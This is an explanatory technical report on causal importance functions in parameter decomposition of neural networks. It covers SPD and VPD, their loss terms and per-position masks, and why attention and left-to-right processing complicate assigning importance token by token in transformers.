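# Causal importance functions for sequences: assigning importance to the parts of a transformer, token by token

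## What is a causal importance function?

A causal importance function is a trained neural network that predicts which parts of another network, called the target model, matter for a given input. For each part, it predicts the lowest strength, from 0 to 1, to which that part could be reduced without changing the target model's output. The function is part of parameter decomposition, a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks have learned. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the function in work on small networks that handle one input at a time.

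### Why researchers take weights apart

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying lists of numbers by matrices, with simple nonlinear steps in between. The entries of the matrices are called weights, or parameters, and they are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The lists that pass between the matrices are called activations, and they change with the input.

Neither neurons nor layers make good units for explaining such a system. A single neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations, and a single computation often spreads over many neurons. Most recent work has therefore looked for better units among the activations. The most popular approach, sparse dictionary learning, finds directions in activation space that are rarely active, and researchers then try to attach a meaning to each. But activations are the inputs and outputs of a computation.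 Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a short account of the company's later work, points out that reading them does not explain the computation in between.

A more technical complaint is that a larger dictionary tends to split one direction into several narrower ones, so the number of "features" depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) gives the example of a layer that applies a single linear map. A dictionary method can keep finding finer features in that layer indefinitely, although the layer does only one thing.

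Their alternative was to decompose the weights. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce a network's errors, stores everything the network learns in its parameters, so the parameters are a natural place to look for separate mechanisms. Suppose a network has learned that the sky is blue. That fact may be spread across many neurons in several layers, but Braun and colleagues contend that it is stored along a single direction in the space of all parameters. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on a prompt that uses the fact, while removing the direction entirely should not affect the output on a prompt about tax law.

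They wanted a decomposition to meet three requirements. The parts should sum to the original weights, which they call faithfulness. Any one input should need as few of the parts as possible, and each part should be simple. Faithfulness guards against endless splitting, since superfluous parts would push the sum away from the original weights.

The simplest part a weight matrix can have is a rank-one matrix, a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. In this field such a part is a subcomponent. The row is its read direction and the column its write direction. When activations arrive, their dot product with the read direction gives a single number, the inner activation, and the subcomponent adds that multiple of its write direction to the result. A matrix with two rows and three columns can split into three subcomponents:

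```
[ 1  0 -1 ]     [ 1  0  0 ]     [ 0  0  0 ]     [ 0  0 -1 ]
[ 0  1 -1 ]  =  [ 0  0  0 ]  +  [ 0  1  0 ]  +  [ 0  0 -1 ]
```

The last subcomponent has the read direction (0, 0, 1) and the write direction (−1, −1). For the input (0, 0, 1), the three inner activations are 0, 0 and 1, so the last subcomponent produces the whole result, (−1, −1), and removing the other two would not change it.

The matrix has rank two, so a standard factorisation such as singular value decomposition would return at most two pieces. Parameter decomposition allows more because trained networks often store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. In the example, three inputs share a two-dimensional space.

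### From gradient estimates to a learned function

The first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), used much bigger parts. Each was a full set of weights for the entire network, so the method needed a lot of memory. To decide which parts to use for an input, Braun and colleagues ran the target model forwards and then backwards to obtain gradients, and used these to estimate how strongly the output depended on each part. They used estimates because an exact calculation would have taken one forward pass for every possible combination of removed parts. They then kept the parts with the highest estimates, up to a fixed number k for each batch of inputs, and trained the sum of those parts to reproduce the target model's output.

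Both steps caused trouble. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but removing a part is a large change, and the estimate can fail badly where gradients are close to zero. The number k has to be chosen in advance, and for a realistic model nobody knows how many mechanisms an input uses. In one toy network with 50 neurons, APD had divided the output matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per input feature. When Bushnaq and colleagues returned to the same network without a fixed k, they found that the matrix behaved as one indivisible block of rank 50, and they attribute the earlier result to a poorly chosen k. A fixed cut-off also means that the parts left out receive no gradient on that input, so training on it cannot directly restore a part that was left out by mistake.

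Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) replaced both the gradient estimates and k with a trained function that predicts how much of each subcomponent each input requires. The APD paper had already listed learned masks as a possible remedy for its poor estimates.

### Importance as ablatability

To ablate a subcomponent means to scale it down during a forward pass, partly or to zero. The number that multiplies it is its mask: a mask of 1 leaves the subcomponent whole and a mask of 0 removes it. Causal importance, written g, is the lowest mask a subcomponent can receive on a given input without changing the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues turn this into a rule for generating masks:

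m = g + (1 − g)r, where r lies anywhere between 0 and 1.

If a subcomponent has g = 0.3 and r = 0.5, then m = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so the subcomponent runs at 65 per cent of its strength. The mask has its minimum value of 0.3 at r = 0, and at r = 1 the subcomponent runs at full strength. The mask is always 1 when g = 1 and can take any value from 0 to 1 when g = 0.

Each subcomponent has its own r, and the definition requires the output to stay approximately the same for every combination of values. So a subcomponent with g = 0 must be irrelevant at any strength from zero to full, whatever happens to the other unimportant subcomponents. Importance can also be partial. A value of 0.95 means that one can remove up to five per cent of the subcomponent.

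A subcomponent can be active without being causally important. The small matrix above can be extended into a two-step network whose second step multiplies by the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, then sets negative numbers to zero, an operation called ReLU. The input (0, 0, 1) becomes (−1, −1), then (−1, −1, 2), and finally (0, 0, 2). In the second matrix, the subcomponent that feeds the first output has an inner activation of −1, but the ReLU removes its contribution at any mask, so its causal importance is 0. The subcomponent that feeds the third output has an inner activation of 2, and any mask below 1 lowers the output, so its causal importance is 1. Such interference is common in superposition, and most of it never reaches the output.

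The definition covers every combination of masks because switching off all the supposedly unimportant parts at once, though easier, can miss parts that matter. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the SPD paper, gives the example of two parts that push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it. A single joint test would therefore count both as unimportant. The stricter definition counts both as important, which seems right, since the model is running both.

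### Three losses and a tug of war

The definition covers infinitely many combinations of masks, so no one can compute g by checking them all. Instead, SPD trains the causal importance function and the subcomponents together by minimising a weighted sum of losses. A loss is a number that measures how far the current solution falls short.

The faithfulness loss is the average squared difference between each entry of the original weight matrices and the corresponding entry in the sum of the subcomponents. Minimizing it keeps that sum close to the target model's actual weights.

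To compute the stochastic reconstruction loss, each training step draws a random r for every subcomponent, computes the masks, runs the model with the masked weights and compares its output with the original model's. Toy networks use squared error for this comparison, and language models use KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. One random draw per step was enough. Masking all layers at once gives a noisy signal, so Bushnaq and colleagues add a second version of this loss that masks one layer at a time.

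The importance minimality loss adds up the values of g themselves, each raised to a power p that the researcher picks.

Reconstruction pushes the values of g toward 1, while minimality pushes them toward 0. If only reconstruction mattered, g could return 1 for everything. All masks would then be 1, and the masked model would be identical to the original, so it wouldn't show which parts matter. With minimality alone, g would return 0 for everything, and random masks would be applied even to parts the model needs for that input.

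For the two-step network, we can calculate the value of g that best balances output error against the penalty. The needed subcomponent contributes 2 to the output, so with mask m the output falls short by 2(1 − m), which equals 2(1 − g)(1 − r). The square of this, averaged over all r, is 4(1 − g)²/3. With a penalty of β times g added, the total is smallest at g = 1 − 3β/8. At β = 0.003, the weight on this loss for the smallest toy network in the SPD paper, g is about 0.999. At β = 0.8, g drops to 0.7 and the masks start to damage the output. The unneeded subcomponent causes no error at any mask, so even a tiny penalty reduces its g to 0.

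Experiments with a toy network of 100 input features followed the same pattern. When the penalty was too small, Bushnaq and colleagues found several subcomponents marked as important for a single feature. When it was too large, importances that should have been 1 fell far below it, and reconstruction got worse. Someone still has to choose the weight of the penalty, though they say it needs much less precise tuning than k.

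Random masks also let training correct a g that is wrongly set to 0. A subcomponent with g = 0 is still partly switched on in almost every draw, so it receives gradients. Because the penalty applies to g, it doesn't push the weights themselves to shrink.

### The original function and what it recovered

SPD's original causal importance function is a collection of very small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple feed-forward networks. Each subcomponent has its own MLP, which takes the subcomponent's inner activation, a single number, and outputs another number. In most of the experiments, the MLP has one hidden layer of 16 neurons. A hard sigmoid then changes outputs below 0 to 0 and outputs above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. During training, the flat ends of the hard sigmoid are given a slope of 0.01, because they would otherwise provide no gradient to learn from.

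This is more than enough for the ReLU example, where the small network only has to learn to assign an importance of 0 when the inner activation is −1 and an importance of 1 when it is 2.

This design is limited because a subcomponent gets the same importance on any two inputs that give it the same inner activation, even if the rest of the model is doing something different. Bushnaq and colleagues expected realistic models to need a more expressive function, perhaps one with access to the inner activations of all subcomponents, or to later layers, where an effect might still cancel out. Transformers would eventually need functions that read the whole sequence.

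According to the SPD paper, its method is compatible in principle with any way of predicting g. A very powerful function could still be a concern, because in dictionary learning a very powerful encoder can detect a feature that the network itself may not represent in any usable form. There is some reason to think SPD avoids this problem, since even an elaborate function acts only through masks on weights that must sum to those of the target model, and the random draws blur any information it might encode in exact mask values.

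The test case with the clearest right answer is a toy model of superposition, a feed-forward network that compresses a list of features through a narrower layer and then reconstructs them. On sparse inputs, the network needs only the columns of its weight matrix that belong to the features present, so a correct decomposition should return the individual columns. Bushnaq and colleagues tested one version with 5 features in 2 dimensions and another with 40 features in 10. They measured how well the direction of each column matched that of its closest subcomponent (1 is a perfect match) and how their lengths compared (1 means equal length). Braun and colleagues had reported the same measures for APD.

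| Toy model | Method | Match in direction | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD already found the right directions, but its parts were roughly 7 to 11 per cent too short. SPD nearly removed the shortfall. In the smaller model, it started with 20 subcomponents. Five of them each took on one column and the other fifteen shrank to a negligible size, so SPD did not need the correct number in advance. This is good evidence that the losses can find the right parts when those parts are rank-one matrices that each depend on a single feature, but weaker evidence about anything larger. SPD also found the expected parts in toy networks with two and three layers, though the outcome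 varied with the random starting point.

### How causal is causal importance?

The definition is a little weaker than the word "causal" implies. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adopts it but notes that ablations are "not truly causal", because they are subject to interactions within the model. The effect of removing one part depends on which other parts are still there.

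Suppose a model has a backup mechanism, so that either of two subcomponents can produce the output by itself. Removing either one does no harm, but removing both ruins the output. They cannot both have an importance of 0, because the masks would sometimes remove both at once. The function can give the first an importance of 1 and the second 0, or the reverse, and either choice satisfies the definition. A subcomponent is therefore important only as part of a chosen set, and another set might have worked equally well.

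Philosophers often say that one thing causally depends on another if it would not have happened without it. Some networks repair themselves, with later parts making up for a missing earlier one. The SPD paper concedes that a subcomponent may then count as causally important for an output that does not causally depend on it. So "causal importance" is best taken as a technical term for the lowest safe mask, given that every other mask stays within its own permitted range.

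### The parts of a transformer

The toy networks above take one input and return one output, so each subcomponent has one importance per input. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies a position in the sequence, and at every position the model predicts the next token.

An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each position. Each layer in turn computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back in. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

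Each layer has two blocks, an MLP and attention. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector with one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down with a second matrix. Only attention moves information between positions. It has four matrices. The query matrix turns a position's vector into a query, which roughly describes what information would be useful at that position. The key matrix turns each position's vector into a key, which describes what information that position can provide. The dot product of a query and a key is an attention score, which is high when the two match well.

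A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The value matrix computes a value vector for each position, containing the content to pass along. The attending position receives the weighted average of these vectors, and the output matrix writes it into the residual stream. A position with a weight close to zero contributes almost nothing to this average, even if its value vector is large.

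The models in this report use left-to-right attention, in which each position can attend to itself and earlier positions but not later ones. Otherwise, a model learning to predict the next token could read that token directly from the input.

Most transformers run several attention heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own queries, keys, values and attention weights. In practice, the matrices of all the heads in a layer are joined into larger ones, so a rank-one subcomponent of the query matrix can affect several heads at once.

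### The language model that VPD takes apart

For their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a small language model of this kind and decomposed it with adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). VPD is the successor to SPD and adds masks chosen to do as much damage as possible. The target model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. It has four layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers per position, MLPs that expand to 3,072, and six attention heads per layer with 128 dimensions each. It handles up to 512 tokens at a time and has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. The training text came from an uncopyrighted subset of the Pile, a large public collection. Attention rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so a score can change with the distance between two tokens.

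VPD decomposes the query, key, value and output matrices of attention and the two MLP matrices in every layer, 24 matrices in all. It does not decompose the embedding or unembedding matrices. It starts with 38,912 subcomponents, 9,728 per layer. For each matrix, it also adds a remainder equal to any difference between the matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. The remainder's causal importance is defined as 0.

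By the end of training, only 9,972 of the subcomponents were still in use, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The first layer has 3,709 of them, the second 848, the third 1,943 and the fourth 3,472. At a typical position, about 205 subcomponents have an importance above zero, or 2.1 per cent of those in use. A decomposition on this scale takes a lot of computation, and larger models need more. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, propose a variant that needs less computation because it recovers only the parts that process chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one component.

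Each subcomponent is named for its location in the model. In 1.attn.q:308, 1 means the second layer, since layers are numbered from 0, "attn" means the attention block, "q" means the query matrix, and 308 is the subcomponent's number within that matrix. This subcomponent is active on forms of "to be" and similar linking verbs. In the key matrix of the same block, 1.attn.k:218 is active on the word "it". 2.mlp.down:2359, in the second MLP matrix of the third layer, is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon that begins a smiley.

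## What does "important at this token" mean?

"Important at this token" can refer to an input token, to a part of the model over a whole sequence, or to a part of the model at one position. Causal importance in a transformer concerns a part at one position. Christensen and Smith use a fragment that helps distinguish these meanings: "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". Suppose a subcomponent of a value matrix responds to the word "bank", and the model is predicting the word after "manager". The importance of the first "bank" as an input token is how much it contributes to that prediction. The subcomponent is important over the sequence if the model needs it anywhere in the fragment, and important at the first "bank" if the model needs it at that position.

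### Tokens, sequences and positions

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, measured how much input tokens matter. They wrote the final vector at a position, which mixes information from all the tokens so far, as a sum with one term per input token. They then left out one token's term and recorded how much the probability of the next word changed. By this measure, language models rely mostly on words that often occur together, and after that on grammatical links and repeated mentions of the same thing. Such a score could show that the second "bank" matters more than the first, but not which weights are responsible.

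Research on circuits looks at parts of the model instead. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. Automatic methods for finding circuits usually give each connection one score for the whole input. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, showed two ways this goes wrong. A connection can have a positive score at one position and a negative score at another, and these cancel when summed. A connection with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

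They measured both problems in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing the cancellation changed 17.1 per cent of the connections ranked in the top 1 per cent, while repeating one ranking on different samples of the data changed 3.9 per cent. Ranking by the largest effect at any position, instead of the total over positions, changed 17.5 per cent, against 3.6 per cent between samples. On another task, circuits built position by position matched the model's behaviour about as well as whole-sequence circuits, with far fewer connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still makes one decision per connection for all positions, and notes that this can't reveal whether two circuits use the same connection at different positions.

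Parameter decomposition would have similar trouble with one importance per sequence. A single mask would scale a subcomponent's helpful and harmful effects together, so they could cancel and make the subcomponent look unimportant. In long texts the opposite error is more likely. If the model needs a subcomponent at a random 1 per cent of positions, the chance that it needs it at least once in 512 tokens is 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or 99.4 per cent, so almost every such subcomponent would count as important.

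Values for single positions are more informative. In "I'd like to do something like this", Bushnaq and colleagues found that a subcomponent of the third layer's MLP, 2.mlp.up:401, has an importance of 1 at the first "like" and at "do", and 0 at the second "like". The subcomponent is important mainly on verbs, and only the first "like" is a verb.

### A mask for every position

Per-position importance requires per-position masks. If t stands for the position and c for the subcomponent, the masking rule becomes

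m(t, c) = g(t, c) + (1 − g(t, c)) · r(t, c).

The masked weight matrix at position t is the sum of the subcomponents, each multiplied by its own m(t, c), so different positions can have different matrices. Take the small matrix from the previous section, with its three subcomponents. Masks of 1, 1 and 0 at one position and 0, 1 and 1 at the next give:

```
position 1:  [ 1  0  0 ]      position 2:  [ 0  0 -1 ]
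             [ 0  1  0 ]                   [ 0  1 -1 ]
```

The target model applies the same weights at every position, but masking treats it as if it had a separate copy of the weights for each position, and each copy could be damaged without changing the others. One full sequence of the VPD model needs 512 × 38,912 = 19,922,944 masks, not counting the remainders, while the model has only about 28 million weights outside its embeddings. Most of the masks are free to vary, because with 205 important subcomponents per position, only about 105,000 of the 20 million have an importance above zero.

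Using a separate mask at each position allows a finer test than deleting a subcomponent from the model, which removes it at every position at once. If a subcomponent has an importance of 0 throughout a sequence, deleting it is one of the permitted combinations of masks and should leave the predictions on that sequence intact. If its importance is 1 at one position and 0 at the other 511, the definition allows removing it at those 511 positions but not deleting it from the model.

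"Important at this position" refers to the position where the weights act, which may not be where the output changes. Masking a value subcomponent at "bank" changes the value vector at "bank", but the first affected prediction may be the one after "manager".

### Important for which output?

A subcomponent is important only relative to some output that has to stay the same. A transformer makes a prediction at every position, so we have to choose which predictions count. Bushnaq and colleagues require every prediction in the sequence to stay the same under masking. Christensen and Smith counted only the last prediction when they trained and decomposed their small test model, but they counted every position when they decomposed GPT-2 small.

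The difference is large in the last layer. No attention follows that layer, so at an earlier position its MLP and its query and output matrices can affect only the prediction made there. If only the last prediction counts, all of their subcomponents have an importance of 0 at every earlier position, even if the model relies on them heavily for its other predictions. The last layer's keys and values can still matter at earlier positions, because the final position can attend to them. In the VPD model, the last layer accounts for about 92 of the 205 important subcomponents at a typical position, and many of these would have an importance of 0 if only the last prediction counted.

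Requiring every prediction to survive avoids this, but makes an individual importance harder to interpret. A value of 1 at "bank" could mean that the model needs the subcomponent to predict the very next token, or a token two hundred places later, or both. (One can also recompute the importances for a single chosen prediction.)

The output doesn't have to be a prediction. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses the output of the weight matrix being decomposed. An encoder that works on one token at a time uses the residual stream to select which components are on. Training minimises the squared distance between the matrix's real output and the output of those components.

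The local standard can change whether a subcomponent counts as important. In the previous section's example, the ReLU removed a subcomponent's contribution of −1, so that subcomponent has a causal importance of 0. But its contribution does reach the output of its own matrix, and leaving it out would cause an error of 1 there, so it is important by the local standard.

The main advantage of the local standard is that it is easier to train, because the error signal doesn't have to travel back through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues applied their method to matrices in models with billions of parameters. To test how coherent the components were, they gave a language model four examples on which a component was on and one from a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. For an MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, it succeeded 62 per cent of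 the time with their components and 20 per cent with VPD's, which is no better than guessing. This is good evidence that local training produces more coherent components in a larger model, but it doesn't show that those components matter for the model's predictions, which local training doesn't require.

### The two banks

If importance is judged by the model's prediction, the activations at one position may not be enough to determine it. Christensen and Smith illustrate this with the "bank" fragment. A function that uses only the activations at one position must give a subcomponent the same importance at both instances of "bank" if the incoming activations are the same, even though the second instance is probably more important for predicting what follows "manager". The original SPD function has this limitation, and giving it the whole vector instead of the inner activation wouldn't help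 if the vectors at the two positions were equal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value subcomponent contributes 1 to the value vector at each "bank" and nothing elsewhere. The final position attends to the first "bank" with weight 0.05 and to the second with weight 0.60, so the subcomponent contributes 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 to the weighted average there. Ablating it at the first "bank" leaves 0.60, and ablating it at the second leaves 0.05. The attention weights stay the same because they don't depend on the values.

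For simplicity, we take the 0.65 as the output to preserve. We calculate the total loss as in the previous section, here with a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the importances.

| Importance at first "bank" | Importance at second "bank" | Average squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1358 | 0 | 0.1358 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.0007 | 0.0186 | 0.0193 |
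| 0 | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0100 | 0.0108 |

A local function must give both places the same value, so it can produce every row except the last. Setting both values to 0 badly damages the output, while setting both to 1 preserves it but marks a subcomponent as needed where it hardly matters. The best equal values, about 0.93 each, are scarcely better than two ones. A function that could tell the two places apart would have little more than half the loss.

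Whether a part is "unimportant" also depends on how much error one tolerates. Lowering the penalty from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the best importance at the first "bank" from 0 to about 0.94, because even a small contribution is then worth keeping. This also makes the local function's mistake smaller.

By Cao and colleagues' standard, there would be no mistake. The value matrix produces the same vector at both places, so the subcomponent is equally important to the matrix's output at both. The conflict arises only because the prediction depends on what attention later does with the two vectors.

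In practice, two instances of a word often don't have equal activations. Christensen and Smith make an exception for queries and keys in models with absolute position encodings. These models add a different vector at each position, so the two instances differ slightly from the start. The VPD model rotates queries and keys only after the query and key matrices have produced them, so the input to those matrices has no position vector added to it.

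Earlier layers can also separate the two instances. After one attention block, the vector at the first "bank" may already contain something about "river". This has clearly happened with the two instances of "like", where the activation of 2.mlp.up:401 was 12.7 and 19.1 at the two places where it was important, and 2.9 at the second "like". A local function could easily distinguish those cases. The "bank" problem is therefore exact only in the first layer of some models. Deeper in the network, a local function may do rather well, but only if the activations at a position show whether later positions will use them.

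### Two texts with the same beginning

The activations at a token can't reveal how important a part of the model is there when that importance depends on later tokens. This follows from left-to-right attention. No position can attend to later ones, so two texts that begin with the same tokens produce the same activations throughout the shared part. Engineers rely on this when they store the keys and values of a long prompt and reuse them with different continuations. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) uses it to argue that reusing a stored beginning, under fixed conditions, gives exactly the same text as processing everything from scratch.

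Suppose two texts both begin "Anna lives in Rome and Ben lives in Oslo." One continues "Anna speaks" and the other "Ben speaks". To predict "Italian" in the first text, the model may need a value subcomponent at "Rome". In the second text, it needs the one at "Oslo", and "Rome" may be irrelevant. Every activation at "Rome" is the same in both texts, so a function that receives only the tokens up to "Rome" must return the same importance both times, and at least one of the answers will be wrong. Making the function larger or giving it every earlier position and every layer of the target model doesn't help.

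Training would push such a function towards marking too much as important. In the ReLU example, with a penalty of 0.003, the best importance for the needed subcomponent was about 0.999. Suppose the model needs that subcomponent in only one continuation out of a hundred, and the function's inputs don't distinguish that continuation from the others. The average squared error is then a hundred times smaller, and the best importance is 1 − 0.1125, or about 0.89. The function would therefore output about 0.89 in all hundred cases, although the correct importance is close to 0 in ninety-nine of them.

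A function of the past alone can still be right if every prediction has to be preserved. The model may then need the subcomponent at "Rome" for a prediction inside the shared part, such as predicting the token right after "Rome", in which case the subcomponent's importance is high in both texts. How often this happens depends on whether models compute things for immediate use or store them for later.

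*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls these two possibilities breadcrumbs and pre-caching. With breadcrumbs, a model computes something that helps its current prediction and also happens to be useful at later positions. With pre-caching, it computes something that doesn't help the current prediction but may help later ones.

One experiment used an artificial task in which pre-caching helps. At each step the model receives a random number x and a random switch. If the switch is off, the model has to return x. If it is on, the answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing sin(10x) as soon as x arrives doesn't help with the current answer, and helps later only if one of the next ten switches is on. Ordinary two-layer transformers still learned to compute it in advance. When each switch had a 1 per cent chance of being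 on, their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for models trained without any credit for helping later positions. Always answering 0 gives an error of 1.26.

Wu and colleagues' task fits the argument closely, although they weren't studying parameter decomposition. When switches rarely come on, there is a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) that a given sine is never used. The subcomponents that compute it should have an importance near 0 at that position in those cases, and a high importance in the other 10 per cent. Nothing up to that point indicates which case applies, because the later switches are independent random draws.

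The exception may be more common in ordinary text. When Wu and colleagues trained language models the size of GPT-2 without credit for helping later positions, the models did almost as well as normal ones, which favours breadcrumbs. The gap was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. On this evidence, the exception could cover much of what happens in a model as small as VPD's, and less in larger ones. But the experiment compares separately trained models, so it doesn't show that any particular subcomponent serves the current prediction. This is especially doubtful for keys and values, because they can affect the prediction at their own position only if that position attends to itself.

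A model can also compute features at a position even when they aren't useful there for any prediction. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, attribute this to a transformer using the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at some positions, training builds weights that compute it, and those weights compute it at other positions too. The researchers trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and estimated how much each source of training signal contributed to its representations of squares that had no bearing on the next legal move. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were 2.93 to 9.91 for the shared weights, 0.55 to 3.05 for use at later positions, and −4.69 to 2.74 for the immediate next move, so the next move made no clear contribution. A subcomponent can therefore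 be strongly active at a position only because the same weights are useful elsewhere, and whether that activity affects a prediction depends on the rest of the text.

A different definition could avoid this difficulty. If a subcomponent counted as important at a position whenever any likely continuation would need it, a function of the past could be right every time. That would be a reasonable measure of what the model keeps ready. But it would also mark everything the model stores for possible later use, and much of the aim is to find the few parts that a particular text requires.

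Under the existing definition, the importance at a position can change as a text grows. If all predictions must be preserved, each new token adds a requirement and removes none, so masks that were safe for the short text may fail on the longer one. If only the last prediction counts, importance can fall as well as rise, because every new token changes which prediction is last. In either case, a function that predicts the importance of a subcomponent at "Rome" needs access to the words after "Rome", which the target model doesn't have at that position.

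## Why does attention make importance hard to assign?

Even if a causal importance function takes the whole text as input, including later words, a subcomponent may have no single correct importance value. Attention multiplies queries by keys, then divides a fixed total weight among the positions. The effect of one query or key subcomponent therefore depends on other subcomponents, often at other positions.

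### Every score is a sum over pairs

The attention score between two positions is the dot product of a query and a key. The query matrix is a sum of subcomponents and so is the key matrix, so Bushnaq and colleagues multiply the two sums out. For one attention head, the combined query-key matrix becomes

W_QK = Σ V_c (U_c · U_c′) V_c′ᵀ,

where the sum runs over every pair of a query subcomponent c and a key subcomponent c′. Each V is a read direction, and each U is the part of a write direction that falls within this head. For an attending position t and an attended position s, this gives

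score(t, s) = Σ a_c(t) × (U_c · U_c′) × b_c′(s),

where a_c(t) is the inner activation of the query subcomponent at t, and b_c′(s) is the inner activation of the key subcomponent at s. Each pair adds the product of three numbers: one for the query side, one for the key side, and one for how well the two write directions match. If any of the three is zero, the pair adds nothing. In the second layer of the VPD model, 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents are still in use, which makes 720 pairs for each head.

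A small example with invented numbers shows how ablation changes such a sum. It has two query subcomponents and two key subcomponents, and the middle number in each product is the match between write directions.

| | Key subcomponent 1 (inner activation 1) | Key subcomponent 2 (inner activation 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Query subcomponent 1 (inner activation 2) | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 0 × 3 = 0 |
| Query subcomponent 2 (inner activation 1) | 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 |

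The score is 5.5. Ablating the first query subcomponent removes the first row and lowers the score by 2. Ablating the first key subcomponent removes the first column and lowers it by 2.5. Ablating both lowers it by 2.5 rather than 4.5, because the row and column share a term that can be removed only once.

Removing either member of a pair removes the pair's whole term, so the importance belongs to the pair, and there is no principled way to divide it between the two. Partial masks multiply the term by the product of the two masks, so masking both members to half strength leaves a quarter of it. Suppose a term can lose at most 19 per cent of its size before the output changes too much. Importances of 0.9 and 0.9 are then acceptable, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but so are 1 and 0.81, or 0.81 and 1. If the entire term must be kept, both members must have an importance of 1, and a count of important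 subcomponents counts one contribution twice.

A single importance also covers many pairs. The query subcomponent at position t pairs with every key subcomponent at every position up to t, and a key subcomponent at position s pairs with the query subcomponents at s and all later positions. An importance of 1 means that at least one of these pairs matters, but it doesn't show which.

### Only differences between scores count

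Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. For example, three positions with scores of 5, 4 and 3 get weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose one key subcomponent supplies 3 of each score.

| Where the key subcomponent is absent | Scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 5, 4, 3 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| At all three positions | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
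| At the first position only | 2, 4, 3 | 0.090, 0.665, 0.245 |
| At the second position only | 5, 1, 3 | 0.867, 0.016, 0.117 |
| At the third position only | 5, 4, 0 | 0.727, 0.268, 0.005 |

Deleting the subcomponent from the whole model would change nothing here, but removing it at any single position changes the attention. So a subcomponent may have an importance of 1 at every position even though it can be safely deleted from the model.

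Training would push towards those high values. If the function gave the subcomponent an importance of 0 at all three positions, each position would get its own random mask, and the scores would no longer shift together. The second position's score would overtake the first's whenever its random number was higher by more than 1/3, which has a probability of 2/9. Moving the constant part into the remainder, the part of the matrix not covered by the subcomponents, wouldn't help, because the remainder also gets a separate mask at each position.

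The query subcomponent in the same pair gets the opposite result, because its mask at the attending position scales all three terms by the same factor. As long as the key subcomponent runs at full strength everywhere, weakening the query subcomponent lowers every score by the same amount, so attention doesn't change. The definition therefore gives the query subcomponent an importance of 0 and the key subcomponent an importance of 1 at three positions, even though the pair does nothing for the model. The two subcomponents share a term, but they aren't interchangeable when masks can vary by position.

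*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that adding the same constant to all the scores in a softmax leaves the attention weights unchanged. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) applies this to the key bias, a fixed vector that some transformers add to every key, and concludes that it plays "no role" in attention. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) agrees and counts key biases among the parameters that designers never have to include. A key subcomponent with the same inner activation at every position behaves like a key bias. Removing it at every position has no effect on attention, but masking it at only some positions would distort the attention weights.

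Softmax can hide a subcomponent's importance as well as create it. Suppose three positions have attention scores of 10, 2 and 1, and two key subcomponents each contribute 4 of the 10. The first position then has a weight of 0.9995. Removing one of the two subcomponents lowers its score to 6 but its weight only to 0.976, while removing both lowers its score to 2 and its weight to 0.422. If the output stays acceptable after the small drop in weight but not after the large one, each subcomponent is a backup for the other, and the earlier problem of choosing between backups also arises within a single attention score.

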